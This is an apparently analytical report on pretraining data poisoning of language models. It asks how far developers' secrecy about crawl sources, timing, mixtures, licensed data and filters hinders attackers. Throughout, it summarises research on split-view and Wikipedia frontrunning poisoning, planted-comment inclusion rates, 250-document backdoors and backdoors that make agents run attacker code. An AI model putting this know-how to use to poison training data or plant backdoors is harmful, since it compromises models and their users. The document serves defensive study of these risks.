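California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, reports on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are working to comply.

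Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the state's training-data law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The lawsuit makes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, whose protections include speech, property and due process.

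On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026. xAI has also published a training-data summary for its Grok 4.5 model under the EU's rules. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI reports using all six of the Commission's categories of data source.

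Even if California wins the lawsuit brought by xAI, a high-level summary would not have to include filter thresholds or mixture proportions. The lawsuit therefore matters more to copyright owners than to anyone trying to get text past a filter.

### The reasons developers give

None of these developers cites poisoning as a reason for withholding details. OpenAI cited competition and safety in 2023, and xAI relies on the commercial value of its trade secrets. In their EU summaries, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not explain their omissions. The "safety implications" in the GPT-4 report could in principle include poisoning, but OpenAI gave the same reason for withholding the model's size and hardware, which would be more useful to someone building a rival model than to someone planting poisoned text.

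Copyright is probably another motive, though the companies do not state it in these documents. A developer that lists its sources gives rights holders evidence for a lawsuit, and the EU designed its summaries partly to help rights holders. The AI Accountability Lab observed in August that no provider had mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

Protection from poisoning therefore looks like a side effect of secrecy that companies maintain for other reasons. This weakens the fourth premise, that the details will stay secret for as long as a developer relies on their secrecy. A company that hides its filters from competitors may reveal them once competitors have caught up, without considering how this would help a poisoner. Judges and regulators may also order disclosure after weighing trade secrets against authors' rights, without anyone raising the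 risk of poisoning.

For now, the limits the Commission set to protect trade secrets happen to cover most of what a poisoner would want to know. The table shows what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have officially disclosed about each of the five unknowns for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Unknown | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl sources and dates | Common Crawl and its own crawl, about March 2013 to May 2026; categories of site, no list | Common Crawl and its own crawl, March 2024 to July 2026; categories of site, no list | Names its crawlers and some sectors; cut-off of January 2025, with possible later updates |
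| Licensed corpora | Partnerships that may include access to non-public archives; no partners named | Has licences for text and images; no partners named | Private datasets on subjects such as mathematics; no names |
| Filters and thresholds | Filters for quality, safety and duplicates; no thresholds | Filtering and scoring to remove illegal content; no thresholds | Filters for quality, safety and duplicates; no thresholds |
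| Rewriting | Synthetic data from three named GPT models and others; no word on rewritten web pages | Synthetic data from unnamed models; no word on rewritten web pages | Synthetic data from Gemini 3 models; no word on rewritten web pages |
| Data mixture | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; no shares | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; no shares | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; no shares |

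## Not knowing which pages are crawled, and when

Not knowing which sites a closed developer crawled hinders some attacks more than others. Some methods work only if the attacker knows exactly which addresses the developer will download, or roughly what hour it will download them. Others require neither, but more attempts fail without that knowledge.

### Attacks that need a published list or timetable

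Most studies of poisoning assume an attacker can already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could gain that ability. It considered an attacker with little money or skill and no inside information, and described two methods that could have worked on datasets in wide use at the time. Both relied on facts that the datasets' maintainers had published.

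Split-view poisoning applies to datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Many large image datasets are distributed this way because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from sharing the pictures themselves. Maintainers publish an index of addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, someone else can buy it and decide what every address on it returns. Later users of the dataset then receive a different picture from the one the maintainer saw. An attacker needs the index but does not need to know when the dataset will be downloaded, because the buyer controls the domain for as long as the payments continue.

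Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets was hosted on lapsed domains that anyone could buy. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of the pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image-recognition model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures per target in their own copy, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The model mislabelled the target picture as intended in 60 per cent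 of cases. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack using this method and found none.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash with each image's address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different one, so the user's software can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted the idea, and the researchers added an option for checking hashes to the most popular download tool. But checking hashes can also discard harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals. Many sites had presumably just resized or re-encoded their images. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues,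 many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, as did three more released since the paper first appeared.

Withholding the index would also have stopped this attack, since attackers would not have known which domains to buy. Hashes stop it while keeping the index public, which is closer to what Kerckhoffs asked for. Most of a text corpus is not exposed to this attack. Common Crawl distributes stored copies of pages, so everyone who downloads a given crawl gets the same text, and a developer with its own crawler can train on the copies it saved. A closed developer that downloads images listed in a public index is as exposed as anyone else.

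The second method, frontrunning poisoning, depends on timing. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, so people who build training sets use the complete snapshots it offers on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment is unlikely to appear in a snapshot. If it does, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even though editors remove it from the site soon afterwards.

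Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot process would copy a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour, because the process followed a public schedule and a regular order. Using these predictions and 18 months of records on how fast editors reverted edits, but making no edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure, although the estimate also allows only one try per article. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent, which is worrying because training sets in those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

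Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to the snapshots. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not predict when a given article would be copied. Malicious edits last about two and a half hours on average, so this would protect some 89.5 per cent of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot by a factor of five. Neither change would catch edits too subtle for moderators to notice, and articles that few people watch would remain easier targets. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

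A random copying order would be a key in the sense of the previous sections. Wikimedia could publish everything about its method except the order, and could easily draw a new order for every snapshot. Closed developers can't hide Wikimedia's timetable, but they can hide which snapshot they used. There are 24 snapshots a year, and an edit that editors undo appears in only one. An attacker who didn't know which snapshot mattered would have to get the same edit past the same editors many times, and the editors would soon notice. Not knowing the snapshot date is therefore a real obstacle, though it protects only a tiny part of a corpus such as Olmo 3's.

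Timing matters so much on Wikipedia because people remove planted text. On an unmoderated site, the text can stay for years, so an attacker can wait for a crawler without knowing its schedule. Not knowing the date then leaves the attacker unsure which model the text will reach, if any. Carlini and colleagues concede that their defenses do not work for collections such as Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no curator who could spot a malicious change. The best they could suggest was to trust content only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them.

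### An attacker with neither list nor timetable

The estimate of 0.13 per cent that Graf and colleagues reached for planted comments is for an attacker of this kind. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that one attempt to plant text ends with that text in the final corpus. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text got through the steps before:

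P(inclusion) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extractor keeps the text) × P(document passes the filters)

The researchers worked on stored copies of pages with comments, taken from one of Common Crawl's rounds in late 2025, and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words, ran the Resiliparse extractor on the result, and applied the filters from Dolma 3. The table follows 100,000 pages through these steps and shows the three filters separately.

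| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The document passes the rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 704 |
| The document passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The document passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The remaining 134 pages are the 0.13 per cent. Graf and colleagues give 0.15 per cent in their introduction and do not explain the difference, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties.

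Most of the losses had little to do with the poison. A page in Portuguese fails the English filter whatever its comments contain, and a very short page fails the length rule. When the researchers left the genuine comments in place, 7.2 per cent of the documents passed the filters, compared with 5.5 per cent with planted comments, a difference they do not consider significant. They also reworded the planted text over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly increase how much of it passed.

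Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber Wikipedia's, which make up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try to poison every page in the crawl to reach that number, so a realistic campaign would poison far fewer documents.

The first figure in the chain is probably too high. A page can display old comments but no longer accept new ones, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have protections against automated posting that are not visible in a stored copy. In an appendix, they count 372,883 pages with comments in 100 archive files from the same round. That is more than the total number of pages in their main sample of 200 files, and they do not reconcile the two numbers. Fewer than a quarter of the pages in the appendix took comments from people without an account. If that share held in the main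 sample, an attacker who created no accounts would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03 per cent.

The chain omits a factor that matters more for the value of secrecy. The estimate treats every page as crawled, because all the pages in the sample came from a past crawl. A real attacker has to choose pages beforehand, and the crawler might skip some of them, or fetch them before the text appears, after a moderator has deleted it, or after the developer's cut-off date. If *c* is the share of chosen pages that the crawler fetches at a useful time, the inclusion probability is *c* times 0.13 per cent. That is about 0.07 per cent if *c* is a half, and about 0.013 per cent if *c* is a tenth.

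An attacker who doesn't know which pages are crawled, or when, therefore needs 1/*c* times as many attempts as the 100,000 to a million that Graf and colleagues think it would take to place 250 documents. An attacker who knew the crawl list and dates could bring *c* close to one, so hiding them multiplies the work by at most 1/*c*. Nobody outside the companies can measure this factor. It would be large for a developer that crawled a small, unusual selection of sites once, and small for a developer that crawled most of the public web and recrawled it often.

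Developers can lower the odds of poisoning without relying on secrecy. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or holding comments to stricter standards than the rest of the page. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating the page with more suspicion if visitors added text in between.

### Text in advertisements

The same study found that text in automated adverts does not reach a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same Common Crawl round. About 93 per cent were empty placeholders. They could not classify most of the rest, 0.15 per cent were image banners, and none contained a text advert. This is because an advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores the page without running them.

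A closed developer's crawler might run the scripts, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a crawler that did. Most advert slots now filled, but in 76 per cent of cases the advert sat in a separate frame, whose content browsers hide from the surrounding page. Another 5.6 per cent of slots put text on the page itself, but the researchers found only links that Google generates automatically and stray program code there, and nothing an advertiser had written.

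The advertising result holds whether or not a crawler runs a page's scripts, so an attacker would gain nothing from learning which method a developer uses. The same is true for comments, which generally appear in a page's code either way. The advertising test left out sponsored articles and other placements that a site's owner approves, and it covered only pipelines that take text from a page's code. A pipeline that read pictures of pages might pick up adverts that the tested pipeline missed.

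### Common Crawl as a stand-in for closed crawlers

HALFLIFE's figures describe a closed developer's corpus only as far as Common Crawl resembles what that developer collects. One advantage of using Common Crawl is that many websites refuse automated visitors, whether through robots.txt, request limits or contracts, and a sample from a real crawl already reflects those refusals. Common Crawl is also an ingredient of many corpora. It supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora. OpenAI and Anthropic both name it in their EU summaries. Outsiders can therefore inspect the source of that part of the companies' data, though they don't know which rounds of the crawl the companies used.

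Graf and colleagues caution that the companies' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope and frequency, and in how the companies filter the results. Site owners can admit one crawler and block another, so two crawlers designed for the same purpose may collect different pages. Google says it aims to fetch as many pages as possible on each visit without overloading the server, which suggests that it covers individual sites more thoroughly than a crawler that only samples pages. A crawler that returns more often is also more likely to collect text before a moderator deletes it.

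If pages with comments were twice as common in a closed developer's crawl as in Common Crawl, the estimated inclusion probability would rise to about 0.27 per cent, and if they were half as common, it would fall to 0.07 per cent. For the difference in scope alone to cut the attacker's chances a hundredfold, the developer's crawler would have to avoid nearly every page with comments. A company might do that on purpose, but it is unlikely to happen by accident in a crawl broad enough to supply trillions of tokens. Common Crawl is a reasonable guide to the kinds of page in a large web corpus, but a poor guide to whether a particular page is included or when it was crawled.

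### What a crawler's visit reveals

The companies disclose much more about their crawlers than about what those crawlers collect. A crawler sends a short identifying text, called a user agent, with each page request. OpenAI lists four user agents. GPTBot collects training material, OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search features, OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when a user's question requires them. Anthropic has separate crawlers for training (ClaudeBot), search, and users' requests.

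Anyone can copy a user agent, so the companies also publish their crawlers' IP addresses. PPC Land counted 21 blocks of addresses in OpenAI's file for GPTBot in August 2026. Site owners can check a visitor that claims to be from Google by comparing its address with Google's published ones and by looking up the host name behind it. Published addresses help site owners decide which crawlers to admit, and also let them tell from the server's log when GPTBot visited. Someone who has only left a comment on another person's site cannot see that log.

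Even a site's owner learns little about training from a crawler's visit. OpenAI says the content GPTBot collects "may be used in training", and Anthropic describes ClaudeBot just as cautiously. Filtering happens after the visit, and in a pipeline like Dolma 3's it removes most documents.

The names of the crawlers do not reliably separate training from search. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both purposes, so a visit from the search crawler can supply training text. Google does not have a separate training crawler. Site owners can write robots.txt rules for Google-Extended, but these only affect how Google may use the pages its existing crawlers fetch. According to Google's *Changelog*, Search, Shopping, News, Gemini and other products share the same crawling infrastructure. A site's log entry looks the same whether the page goes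 into a Gemini model or only into the search index.

Crawling will soon be a less reliable sign that a page is used for training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared line in robots.txt that lets a site refuse AI training, and Anthropic began to recognise it. The line does not control crawling, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Once Google supports it, as planned for 2027, Google's crawlers can still visit a site for Search even if its owner has refused training. The line also does not affect pages that the companies have already collected, according to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*.

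Neither a visit from ClaudeBot nor the lack of one shows whether a page is in Claude's corpus. Besides ClaudeBot's crawl, Anthropic's *model training notice* lists datasets that the company buys, finds openly available or obtains by agreement. Any of these can contain a copy of a page that someone else made years ago, so the page can enter the corpus even if ClaudeBot never requested it.

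## Not knowing the data mixture or the licensed corpora

The data mixture determines how often a model trains on a planted page that has passed the filters, and closed developers keep that mixture secret. How much this secrecy hinders an attacker depends on whether poisoning requires a certain share of the training text or only a certain number of documents. Whether a developer becomes any safer by licensing more of its training text depends on the same thing.

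### Sampling weights

A developer gives each source a weight, the share of training tokens drawn from it. If a training run uses *T* tokens and a source of *S* tokens has weight *w*, the run repeats that source *wT*/*S* times on average. Suppose a developer trains on 1 trillion tokens, and an attacker has placed 300 documents in a forum archive of 10 billion tokens.

| Weight of the archive | Tokens drawn from it | Average passes | Planted documents in training |
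|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60 billion | 6 | 300, six times each |
| 1% | 10 billion | 1 | 300, once each |
| 0.25% | 2.5 billion | 0.25 | about 75, once each |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The attacker did the same work in every row. Source weights in real open projects vary this much. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers weighted each source by its size, so that a run of 400 billion tokens used 89 per cent of every source and repeated no document. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its developers trained a separate model on each large source, raised the weights of the sources that produced good models, and allowed up to six repetitions in a run of 1 trillion tokens. They assumed that their small sources were of high quality and repeated all of them six times.

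The mixture weights can also change during a run. *Gaperon* (2025) trained French-English models on up to six mixes in succession. Web text made up 70 to 80 per cent of the early mixes, and the later ones replaced much of it with selected sources, instruction data and synthetic text. Developers have good reason to keep adjusting the proportions, which strongly affect model performance (*Repetition Mismatch*, 2026). An outsider who learned the proportions for one model, for instance by inferring them from its tokenizer, could not assume that the next model would have the same ones.

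The share of a corpus that an attacker can control depends heavily on the data mixture. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1 per cent of a corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the first Olmo model's pretraining data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of that corpus. In Olmo 3's mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for only 0.04 per cent, so the same edits would come to less than 0.003 per cent. The attacker's share differs about a hundredfold between two corpora from the same institute. If an attack needed a fixed share of the corpus, not knowing the mixture would be a serious obstacle.

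### A share of the corpus or a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training tokens, and their denial-of-service backdoor needed about 0.001 per cent. But they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so that share was always a million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack depended on the share or the number of poisoned tokens.

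*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. This is the study by Anthropic and its partners mentioned earlier, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size and 100 were not. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. They also trained the two smallest, with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each of these eight set-ups and ran each combination three times.

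Souly and colleagues again tested a denial-of-service backdoor. They measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard corpus. Their share of the largest model's corpus was more than 20 times smaller, but the backdoor was no weaker.

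Zhang and colleagues' threshold is consistent with this. Their million tokens would make about 600 documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used. At a tenth of that rate, or about 60 such documents, the attack was not clearly effective. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues' documents may have been longer or shorter.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that a rare trigger hardly occurs in clean text, so more clean text gives the model little evidence against the planted association.

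A mixture also affects how planted documents are spread over a run. A model learns in batches, groups of documents that it processes together before each update to its parameters. To test whether the spread matters, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and poisoned documents made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each poisoned batch. The number of poisoned documents again largely determined the success rate. When the poisoned batches were very dense, the attack needed more poisoned documents for the same effect, perhaps because the model needs several updates in a row to learn the behaviour, but the researchers do not expect such dense batches in a real attack.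 The backdoor also took hold after about four fully poisoned batches, whether they came a quarter of the way through Pythia's original run, halfway or almost at the end.

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps without poison, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly from almost 100 per cent. The speed depended on how they had planted the backdoor, but they had only three cases and drew no rule from them. In a separate test, with five poisoned batches near the end of the run, the success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and the backdoor did not disappear. Clean text helps a developer in this way only if a long stretch of it comes last, but poison that enters through a web crawl is normally scattered over the whole run.

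Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 50 to 100 examples considerably weakened the one they had planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. However, these examples trained directly against the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who did not know what a backdoor did might not include the right examples, and the denial-of-service backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted survived ordinary post-training. Souly and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

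### Harder behaviours and larger models

Models easily learn to produce gibberish or change language, but a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more complex behaviour needs more poison. It targeted command-line agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, an open web corpus, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know the data mixture or anything about the post-training.

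Hu and colleagues report that the backdoor worked for 92.7 per cent of test prompts in the largest model. They gave the agent each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. The command appeared in 50.9 per cent of individual answers. These figures are for a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's own request. When the attacker had to insert the trigger into something else the agent read, the success rate was 10.5 per cent by the 32-try count and 1.8 per cent per answer.

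Hu and colleagues justify their method by noting that a deployed agent will meet a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but it makes the results hard to compare with other studies. A command that appeared independently in 1 per cent of answers would appear at least once in 32 answers about 27 per cent of the time. The method did not produce false alarms on a comparable scale, since without the trigger the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers after post-training.

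The runs with less poison are more directly relevant to the data mixture. The table shows results for the slipped-in trigger after all post-training, measured by the 32-try count.

| Poisoned documents | Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Share of corpus | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
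| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |

The attack failed completely with 250 documents, although that number was enough for gibberish. It also failed in the three runs that used 250 documents with the naturally occurring trigger. The same 50,000 documents worked far better in the middle model than in the largest, which had more clean text. Dilution may matter for harder behaviours, but each row is a single run. Even at the full 0.1 per cent, three runs of the largest model gave success rates between 3.8 and 20 per cent, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

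Model size adds to the uncertainty, because Souly and colleagues trained models of at most 13 billion parameters. The *Gaperon* developers planted harmless triggers that worked in models of up to 24 billion parameters, but they measured the poison by its share of tokens. The *Apertus* (2025) developers, who also built an open model, followed a suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large runs. They included 50 invented conversations twice each to see whether such rare examples would survive realistic post-training.

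Belief manipulation has no rare trigger, so a near-constant count of poisoned documents may not apply to it. The corpus already contains many honest comparisons of printers, for example, and these probably weaken the effect of planted claims that one printer is better than another. Zhang and colleagues tested beliefs only at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined models whose pretraining continued on partly false text, and found that beliefs flipped abruptly and that some were easier to change than others under the same exposure. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. No study has established how many documents would change a belief in a corpus of several trillion tokens.

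The share of training data that is corrupted matters to an attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* relates the loss of quality on clean text to the percentage of corrupted tokens, so an attacker who doesn't know the size of the corpus can't tell how much damage a given amount of text would do.

### When the size of the corpus is unknown

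Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor across the corpus sizes they tested. If that holds for larger corpora, a developer gains little protection against such a backdoor by keeping its corpus size secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report only that their corpora exceed 10 trillion tokens of text. An attacker who had to poison 0.001 per cent of the corpus would need to know its size, because that share is 100 million tokens if the corpus holds 10 trillion and 500 million if it holds 50 trillion. But Souly and colleagues tested nothing larger than 260 billion tokens, so applying the 250-document figure to these developers' corpora means extrapolating at least 38-fold beyond the evidence.

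The number refers to documents that the model trains on, so earlier steps in the pipeline, including the weighting of sources, still reduce the attacker's chances. An attacker who expected to lose three documents in four to a low weight could plant four times as many, but planting more would not help if the developer had dropped the source. Repetition helps the attacker to an unknown degree, because the experiments did not establish whether 50 documents that appear six times each work as well as 300 different ones.

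Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus, small, neglected sources need as much protection as large ones. A source that supplies 0.01 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus still supplies a billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the poison in the successful runs. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that removed 99 per cent of them would leave 250.

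### Edited archives and platforms

How easily an outsider can poison a licensed corpus depends on who writes the text. A newspaper's archive is hard for an outsider to alter because editors choose what goes in, the articles are dated, and the publisher can compare the delivered copy with its own. A press release or a paid article may still get through, but someone at the paper has to accept it. Forums and question-and-answer sites can also license their text, but their users write it, and anyone can become a user. Zhang and colleagues name Reddit and Wikipedia as places where anyone can add text.

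The main announced deals include agreements with news publishers and online platforms. The Associated Press agreed in July 2023 to license part of its text archive to OpenAI. OpenAI reached agreements with the German publisher Axel Springer in December 2023 and with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, in May 2024. Amazon made a deal with the *New York Times* in May 2025 that covers training Amazon's models. Reddit agreed in February 2024 to give Google access to its posts through a data feed. OpenAI reached agreements in May 2024 with Reddit and with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

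These announcements reveal more than the EU summaries do because they name the partners. They still omit what an attacker would need to estimate a source's weight in the training mixture, such as how much text changes hands and how heavily the developer samples it. A named partner's text may not even be in a pretraining corpus, since some deals mainly concern showing articles in a chatbot's answers.

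A developer's licensing deal with a platform may slightly help an attacker by reducing the uncertainty about crawling discussed in the previous section, since a data feed does not depend on a crawler visiting the right thread at the right time. But a feed can include information that a crawler may miss, such as which posts moderators have deleted and how old an account is. A developer could use this information to screen the licensed data better than a crawled copy of the same site.

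Open licences, such as those that cover much of the Common Pile, let anyone copy a text but give no assurance about who wrote it or who can change it.

### Whether a larger licensed share protects a model

A developer might argue that its model is safer because it trains on more licensed text and less open-web text. Hu and colleagues list using trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight among the possible defences. How much licensed text helps depends on how much it reduces the number of planted documents in the training data.

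Suppose a corpus holds 10 trillion tokens of web text, including 1,000 planted documents, and the developer wants half of its training text to come from edited archives. It could keep all the web text and add 10 trillion licensed tokens. The poisoned share would fall by half, but the model would still train on all 1,000 planted documents, four times as many as the simple backdoor needed. Or it could replace a random half of the web text with licensed text, keeping the corpus at 10 trillion tokens. About 500 planted documents would remain, and the attacker would have to plant twice as many to get back to 1,000. Licensed text therefore protects against simple backdoors only to the extent that it replaces text that outsiders can write. To reduce the planted documents a hundredfold this way, the developer would have to discard 99 per cent of its web text.

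Edited archives are too small to fill half of a large pretraining corpus. An archive of 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each holds 10 billion tokens, or 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion. Even if the developer repeated it six times, as the Common Pile's developers did with their small sources, it would supply only about 0.6 per cent of the training text, so filling half would take more than 80 such archives, all repeated six times. Large licensed collections are more likely to come from platforms, where outsiders can write the text.

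Licensed text could help more through its position in the training run. If a developer trained on its edited sources last, the model would finish on text that an attacker could hardly have altered, and some backdoors would fade. Developers already tend to put their best material last to improve quality, as the Gaperon developers did and as Ai2 does in midtraining. But Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows what happens to poisoning in such a phase, and Souly and colleagues found that backdoors faded slowly.

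More clean data can strengthen a backdoor under some conditions. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of that model instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests contained another name or no name, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

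Their explanation is that it was at first unclear whether the odd behaviour belonged to the task or to the name, and the clean examples tied it to the name. The clean data had to resemble the poison closely, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. These results come from fine-tuning, where poison still made up almost 5 per cent of the data after dilution. Newspaper articles added to a web corpus are mostly unrelated to any planted text, so the result gives no reason to expect that licensing would make a pretrained model more vulnerable, though it does show that the amount of clean text is a poor measure of safety.

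Licensed text may protect a model better against planted false beliefs than against backdoors. A large, heavily weighted archive that covered the same subject as the planted claims would add accurate accounts that contradict them. The protection would be strong for widely reported subjects, such as elections or large companies, and weak for a small firm or minor product that newspapers rarely mention. No published experiment has tested this.

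## Not knowing the filters and their thresholds

Most of a large corpus still comes from the open web, and planted text has to pass the developer's filters to be included. In the HALFLIFE study, only 5.5 per cent of the pages on which the text extractor kept a planted comment then passed Dolma 3's filters. Closed developers publish neither their scoring programs nor their thresholds. An attacker who knew both could check planted text before posting it, though how much that would help depends on what the filters measure.

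### What the filters measure

Rule-based filters count things like a document's words, symbols and repeated passages, and compare the counts with fixed limits. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes one open pipeline, traces the rules that most pipelines now share to Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. A language identifier then estimates the probability that a document is in English, and Ai2 kept documents that scored above 0.65.

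Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier to tell two collections apart. One held chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the other held 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The score measures how closely a page resembles the first collection. Other developers define quality differently. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus, uses a small model that imitates a larger model's ratings of how educational each page is, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Organize the Web*.

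Rules and classifiers seem to pick up different properties. The *Dolma* developers applied their rules to web pages already scored for similarity to Wikipedia and were surprised to find that the proportions of high-, medium- and low-scoring pages stayed the same. An attacker who knew that a page would pass one kind of filter would therefore learn little about its chances of passing the other.

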